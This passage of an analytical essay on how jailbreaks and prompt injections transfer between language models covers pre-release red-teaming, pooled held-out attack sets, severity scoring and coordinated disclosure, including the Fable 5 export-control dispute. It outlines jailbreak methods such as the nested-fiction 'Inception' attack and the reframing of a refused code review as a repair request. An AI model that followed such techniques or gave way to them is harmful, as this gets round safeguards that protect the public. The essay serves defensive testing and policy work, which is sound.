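The weaker models are the better choice only if L is more than about 20, meaning that the extra damage from losing all five products at once is at least four times the damage from losing them separately. That is plausible for emergency services that back one another up, but much less so for five unrelated shopping assistants. If the weaker models also share a weakness that breaks all of them 1% of the time, L has to exceed 40.

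Even this overstates the benefit of diversity if attacks transfer from robust models to weaker ones. Suppose four of the five products switch to weaker models, and every attack that breaks the strong model also breaks the weaker ones. All five still fail together 2% of the time, while the expected number of failures rises from 0.1 to 0.42. The real overlap is less complete, since even attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 often failed on other models. So adding weaker models gives some protection against a joint failure, but much less than you might expect from their separate origins. A second model that is as robust as the first but has different weaknesses would be far more useful.

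## What does transfer mean for testing one model alone before release?

Testing a new model alone can show that it is easy to break, but a good result is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because the test doesn't cover attacks that people will later find on other models. This gap has been small so far for the most robust models, since attacks found on weaker models rarely work on them. It may grow as open-weight models become harder to break.

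### The argument

Before a release, testers attack the new model for a limited time and record what works. After the release, people also try attacks found on other models, including models that didn't exist during the test. They can also train a surrogate model on the new model's harmless answers and search for attacks on the surrogate. If any attack that the testers missed works on the new model, the model is more vulnerable than the test suggested.

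The size of the problem depends on two numbers for each other model s. One is nₛ, the number of attacks that people find on it and the testers lacked. The other is tₛ, the share of these that also work on the new model. The expected number of extra working attacks is

Σₛ nₛtₛ.

A transfer rate of 1% sounds harmless, but it gives attackers ten working attacks for every thousand they find elsewhere.

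There is good evidence that testers miss attacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, at least for some kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. If testers find biological-misuse jailbreaks at random, once every five hours on average, a one-hour test has an 82% chance (e^(−1/5)) of finding none.

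Attacks found on other models are less likely to work on a new model that is very robust. In the Arena, no attack from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the true success rate could still be about 1%, in which case about ten in a thousand similar attacks would work.

The claim about surrogates has the least support because it depends on distillation experiments with three pairs of open models, and those experiments included no attacks on closed models.

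### What a 2.5% success rate can leave

The 2.5% success rate on Opus 4.5 in the Arena reruns amounts to about 67 working attacks. Participants had recorded 22 to 44 of these on Opus itself and the other 23 to 45 on other models. Of the attacks recorded on other models, at least 18 were recorded on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also trained, and at most about 27 on the remaining 11 models.

A developer can catch attacks like those from Sonnet by collecting every attack that works on its current models and trying them all on the next one. Attacks from other developers' models are harder for it to get. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, but gave the full data only to UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would receive the attacks from Qwen3 VL, none of which worked on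 Opus, but not the attacks from GPT-5 or Grok 4, some of which did work on Opus.

Some of the 67 would not be useful to a criminal, since participants wrote each one for a particular scenario and some of the successes were probably lucky. But an attacker may need only one that works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that somebody can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

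*PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of image generators, reports success rates above 50% when prompts written for one model were tried on another. It argues that such transfer matters for any regulation that evaluates image generators in isolation. It also suggests that testers could judge a closed model's safety by attacking a weaker model and trying the successful prompts on the closed one. The Arena results show that this method can miss serious weaknesses. Testers who had only the attacks from Qwen3 VL would have found no weakness in Opus 4.5, although participants who attacked Opus directly broke it in 13 scenarios.

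### Borrowing attacks before a release

Transfer also helps testers. They can try attacks that people have already found on other models, which takes far less work than finding new ones.

Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so nobody had tuned any of the 2,679 attacks to it, yet about 430 of them (16%) worked. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% worked, but that rate is slightly inflated because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it in the competition. If at least half of those worked again, its rate without them would be between 37% and 44%. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement therefore seems real.

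A developer could run the same kind of test before release and publish the result. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 said the model resisted prompt injection better than earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rates for different kinds of agent. The Arena reruns gave outsiders an absolute rate, measured on attacks that also let them compare Gemini with its rivals.

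Borrowed texts work best on targets that are no more robust than the source. *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacked models that take both images and text, found that fixed examples mostly failed on more robust models. The strategies behind those examples still worked well when an attacking model used them to write new examples for the target. Both approaches succeeded more than 96% of the time when transferred from GPT-4o to weaker models. A shared collection would therefore be more useful to testers if it recorded the strategies as well as the texts.

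Testers can also reuse an attacker trained on another model. *Climbing the Hill* recommends this partly because training a new attacker for every target is expensive. Testers can use an existing attacker immediately if it already succeeds often on the new target, as one did on GPT-6-Luna. That attacker also succeeded against SecOPD, a defence designed to resist attackers that adapt.

Reusing attacks from other models doesn't replace a fresh search, even where transfer is high. *ARENA* (2026), a study of audio models that is unrelated to the competition, replayed successful attacks from one open model on three others. The attacks worked between 50% and 60% of the time, less often than on the source model, and testers still gained from refining them against each new target.

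### Why passing a fixed set is weak evidence

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks shows only how it responds to those attacks. An attacker can look at a refusal, change the attack and try again, so the most important attacks may be ones that nobody has written yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

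The difference also shows up in recent models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has both kinds of result for one open-weight model. In the company's own tests, a fixed message posing as the user made Beam carry out the attacker's instruction in 3.1% of cases in one simulated workplace and 3.6% in another. With a short warning in the developer's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Before release, Gray Swan ran Shade against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts worked, but outside biology and chemistry, Shade still found a successful attack in most scenarios, including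 those for prompt injection.

These results are compatible, because 200 attempts will often include a success even if each one rarely works. The two tests also used different scenarios and different software around the model, so they don't show how much of the difference came from adapting the attack.

### Testing in 2026

Gray Swan now repeats the Arena regularly. Reflection AI lists rounds in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August. The new rounds keep the attacks current and bring in newer models. CAISI argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers adapt, and it plans to use the competition data to improve its own measurements.

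Developers also paid outsiders to attack their models before release. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it got one by dividing the job into pieces that looked harmless and also using a second, less capable model. In three of these, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had written. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Combining models in this way isn't transfer, but a test in which the attackers had only one model would have missed these exploits.

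Some products also contain more than one model. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. Anthropic included this switch in its prompt injection tests for Fable 5.1. Tests without the switch would have missed any attack that triggers the filter and then works on Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company checked whether jailbreaks from earlier testing periods still worked and ran new rounds of automated attacks. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI found some of those jailbreaks by attacking Sol, the comparison favours Astra, because those jailbreaks were selected for working on Sol. The Arena set was harder on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on Gemini 3 Pro for the same reason.

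Shade had trained against Claude models before it attacked Beam, so the test of Beam relied partly on transferred skill. Reflection AI warns that this makes comparisons between models unreliable. Beam could do better than Claude just because Shade had learned to attack Claude.

Testing continues after release. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes the work as ongoing. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a model that passed its tests in January would not have faced it. Fable 5 was tested extensively, but there was still a public dispute in June over whether somebody had jailbroken it soon after release. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic rejected the claims.

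### Pooled attacks, held out by source

A better pre-release test would start with attacks pooled from many models and several developers. Testers should run each attack several times, since an attack that works a third of the time will usually fail in a single run.

A pool's average success rate can also be misleading. Adding 1,000 attacks from Qwen3 VL to the Arena set would probably have reduced the success rate on Opus 4.5 from 2.5% to about 1.8%, without making Opus any safer. Testers should report a separate rate for each source model and say which attacks came from the target itself.

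Developers should train on the pool because it contains attacks that work. But a model may then learn to recognise those attacks without becoming much better at resisting new ones. Checking for this requires withholding part of the pool from the developer. That part shouldn't be chosen at random, because many attacks are near-copies of each other. One Arena participant wrote 63 versions of a single template, and a random split would put some in training and others in the test. Holding out every attack from certain source models, along with close copies from elsewhere, more closely resembles what happens when people start attacking a model that the developer has never seen.

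In this invented example, a developer trains a new model on attacks from two sources, and an outside institute holds back the attacks from two others.

| Attacks found on | Number | Used in training | Worked on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | 300 | Yes | 1% |
| A weak open-weight model | 500 | Yes | 0% |
| A robust rival | 100 | No | 12% |
| A weak rival | 100 | No | 3% |

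Only 18 of the 1,000 attacks (1.8%) worked, but attacks from the robust rival worked 12% of the time. These are the best guide to the attacks people might find on the next robust model. The table doesn't prove that training on the pool caused the difference, because attacks from robust models are stronger anyway. To check, testers could run the same four sets of attacks on a version of the model from before that training. If training greatly reduced the success rate for the first two sources but hardly reduced it for the others, the model has mostly learned to resist particular attacks.

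If every developer trains on the same pooled collection of attacks, their models may all develop the same gaps. Only attacks from outside the collection could reveal those gaps, which is another reason to hold attacks back.

A government institute seems best placed to keep the held-out set. Developers have reasons not to give rivals attacks on their own models, and UK AISI and CAISI already have the full Arena data. Gray Swan also offers to run its full benchmark on request, so a developer can learn its score without seeing the attacks.

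Testing a new model still requires attackers who adapt to it. As a first check, a pooled set of adversarial prompts can expose known weaknesses in a day, but most of the testers' time is probably better spent searching for new attacks.

### When to test again

The release of a robust open-weight model is a good reason to retest older models, because anyone can use it to find attacks, and attacks that break robust models tend to work on others. The Arena's results are reassuring largely because open-weight models were easy to break at the time.

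That may already be changing. In Reflection AI's tests with the fixed message, DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out the attacker's instruction in 17.9% of cases in one workplace and 10.0% in the other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did in 1,509 attempts, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did in 0.2% of cases or less. Resisting one fixed message doesn't prove that these three models would resist attackers who adapt their messages, but it makes them much more interesting sources of attacks than Qwen3 VL was.

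Developers should judge such a model by how well it resists attacks rather than by its general ability. Across the Arena models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success rates (r = −0.31), which could easily be due to chance. Developers could run the pooled set on each major open-weight release. If the new model resists the attacks about as well as a developer's own model, the developer should search for attacks that work on the new model and test them on its own before somebody else does.

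A new attack method is another reason to retest, and so is a competition that produces attacks on a newly released robust closed model. A developer can also measure how much its original test missed. For example, it could test a model it released six months ago with attacks that people have since found against other models, and compare their success rate with the rate measured before release. Doing this for several models would test the argument against isolated testing much more directly than the Arena did.

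Retesting after release helps less with open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. These developers therefore have more reason to test their models before release using attacks developed against other models.

### Results for groups of models

Testers who run a pooled set of attacks on several models should also report how many models each attack breaks. They could publish the largest number of models that any one attack broke, and the share of attacks that broke at least half the models. Unlike systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), these figures don't require a search for new attacks, but testers have to run the same attacks on every model, with a similar number of tries.

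For misuse, the weakest model may matter most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test built around this idea. The non-profit ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every field tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

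If all four models can give equally useful help, misusing the group costs $58, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own defences. The estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear and says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure.

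## Who needs to know when an attack works on several models?

Every developer whose model is vulnerable needs to know, but the only way to identify them is to try the attack on each model. The tester then has a list of developers to warn, which an attacker could use to choose targets. Most channels for sharing these warnings are new and voluntary, and secrecy agreements restrict some of them.

Software has had a routine for flaws that affect several vendors since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began taking reports of security flaws. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to CERT/CC, which tells all the affected vendors and agrees on a period, usually a few months, in which nobody publishes. The vendors prepare their fixes, and users then learn what to install from a public advisory. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave,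 2026) describes this as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors, under which no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely. The routine works best when there is a specific fix to install, as there was for Heartbleed.

### Two jailbreaks and eight vendors

The closest case for language models is the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public notice (VU#667211). In one jailbreak, called "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the model has no safety rules. In the other, the user asks the model how it should not answer a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. Both worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Mistral, and Inception also worked on Meta's.

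CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems have a systemic weakness, because almost the same wording worked everywhere. The evidence for this is weak. The notice doesn't give success rates, the number of attempts, or results for the same requests without a jailbreak. A strong attack can also work on many models that have no particular flaw in common. And the eight vendors' products didn't run on eight separately trained models, since Microsoft's Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's.

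CERT/CC notified five of the vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, for xAI's Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft is not on the list of notified vendors.

The notice includes a formal statement only from DeepSeek, which argued that the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the reporter's example and that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although it names DeepSeek among the affected services earlier on the same page. DeepSeek never denied that the jailbreak worked, so the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a vulnerability. DeepSeek was right that there was no common code to patch, but the warning is still just as useful to the other vendors.

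### What counts as a fix

According to the notice, various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. CERT/CC doesn't identify them or describe the changes. A vendor could have blocked the reported wording, trained a filter to recognise the technique, or retrained the model. These fixes would protect users to very different degrees, and an outsider who gets a refusal can't tell which one the vendor chose. The notice, last revised four days after publication, still lists every other vendor's status as unknown.

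Developers also disagree about how long a fix should take. Google doesn't accept jailbreaks in its disclosure programme because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both could be true, because filtering out one class of jailbreak is much quicker than training a model that resists the next one. An embargo suits the quick kind of fix, but if the fix is slow, there may never be a date when everybody has finished and publication is safe.

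It would be more useful for each vendor to report how often the attack and its close variants still work on a named model within a stated number of tries. Vendors would have to do this separately because one vendor's fix doesn't protect another's model.

### Warning developers without arming attackers

Dziemian and colleagues gave the Arena's full set of thousands of working attacks only to UK AISI and CAISI, and withheld the attacks on each closed model from rival developers. They used transfer to decide what was safe to publish, releasing 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. This filter is sensible but imperfect, because an attack that failed once might succeed on another try, and a reader could adapt the idea behind it.

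This keeps competitors from seeing a developer's weaknesses. If an attack recorded on one developer's closed model also works on a rival's, the two institutes could warn the rival, but Dziemian and colleagues don't report any arrangement for such warnings.

Developers of robust models may benefit most from a warning that an attack has beaten another robust model. Attacks transfer less often between robust models, but each one that does matters more because attackers have few alternatives. Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones too, but attackers already have many ways to break a weak model, so removing one changes little.

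Every extra recipient also adds risk. Suppose ten developers receive an attack, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before all ten have a fix. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. That risk may be acceptable for a prompt injection that hides an email, but probably not for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon.

The benefits of warning developers differ too. A developer that fixes a prompt injection protects its own users whatever its rivals do. An attacker using the weapon jailbreak needs only one capable model that still answers, so warning nine developers out of ten may achieve little.

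Non-disclosure agreements make it harder to warn others about a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but require participants to sign such an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second vendor about a jailbreak that also works on its model. They want an explicit exception for such reports and another for reports to governments.

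Many developers have no channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better channels, but the programme terms they quote support their complaint.

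### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026, a widely used model went offline for more than two weeks because of a dispute over one reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

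On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government's reasons are known mostly secondhand. It had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials called the source a "highly credible trusted partner". They acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential, narrow jailbreak.

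Anthropic later tested less capable models on the same tasks. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among those that also found the flaws in the Amazon researchers' report. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

These results don't show that the attack transferred. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, examined the report at Anthropic's request (Fortune, 2026). In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review code for security problems. She mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. The researchers then asked the models to repair the code instead, and turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps.

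If Opus answers the direct request to review the code, that request already succeeds close to 100% of the time, so rewording it can add almost nothing. To test for transfer, someone would have to find another model that refuses to review the code, then check whether asking it to repair the code instead changes its answer.

Anthropic's comparison helps answer the separate question of whether the bypass gave attackers anything new. It apparently did not for the flaws in the report, but the researchers had used known flaws and ones they had planted themselves. Fable 5 might also repair, and so reveal, flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but it doesn't describe a test on harder, undiscovered flaws.

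To fix this, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and replies, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. This is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what other models can't provide, but the fix can look odd because the user may lose very little. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

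Moussouris argued that the requests worked because they were defensive, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That hostility can't be the whole explanation if, as DW reports, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

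Outside critics of Anthropic's position focus on who should judge a jailbreak, and few outsiders seem to have defended the order itself. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have reasons to understate them. CNAS accepts that the government should assess severity and may sometimes need to cut off public access, but wants a predictable process. Officials did have some reason to take a report seriously because, as CNAS notes, UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours in single-turn conversations and within days in longer agentic tasks.

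### How severe is a jailbreak?

After the episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The early version that Anthropic published in July runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Assessors score a jailbreak on four properties and add up the scores:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
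- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

None of the four properties counts how many models or vendors a jailbreak affects. Breadth measures whether an attack is universal, which is different from whether it transfers. Wide transfer might even reduce the score. If a jailbreak works on five equally capable models, an assessor scoring one of them might count the other four as existing tools that give an attacker the same help. The assessor could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model with what the others provide without the jailbreak, but the draft doesn't specify that comparison.

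The comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The capability gain would have been high when no other tool could find the flaw, but is zero now that every scanner detects it.

A weakly protected rival can have a similar effect. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on safeguarded Claude models. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave attackers no more help than GLM-5.3 does would now deserve a lower score, even if Fable 5 had not changed. Zhipu can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded, so in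 this case the maintainers of the software under attack need a warning more than other AI developers do.

0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, does count how widely a jailbreak works. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3D),

where V is the share of tested vendors affected, M the share of tested models affected, T the jailbreak's flexibility across subjects and D the danger of the output. Suppose T and D are both 0.5. A jailbreak that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models scores 3.65, and one that works on all of them scores 7. The result depends on which models the assessors test, since leaving out the robust ones would raise it.

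CNAS suggests addressing transfer when investigating a reported jailbreak, by reproducing the jailbreak and its variants and testing them on models from across the industry. This would be more informative than a single score because it would show which vendors to warn.

The industry hasn't settled on a scale for grading jailbreaks yet. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed one in November. The proposed scale uses capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws.

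### From proposals to working channels

The case for shared reporting predates the Fable 5 dispute. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a paper whose 34 authors observe that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone affected.

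Part of this now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that feeds reports into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it an early step that depends on developers choosing to take part.

Some developers also warn one another privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, they have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum doesn't report how many they shared or how many led to a fix, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies that aren't members.

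Anthropic's new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no secrecy agreement, and researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors. However, it pays nothing and covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. The White House launched a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in July, but Moussouris describes it as coordinating repairs to open-source software and critical infrastructure, not to AI models.

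Incident reporting rules are unlikely to fill these gaps. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warned in May against confusing incident reporting with information sharing, because the two serve different purposes. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone misuses it may not count as an incident, even though a warning would help most at that point.
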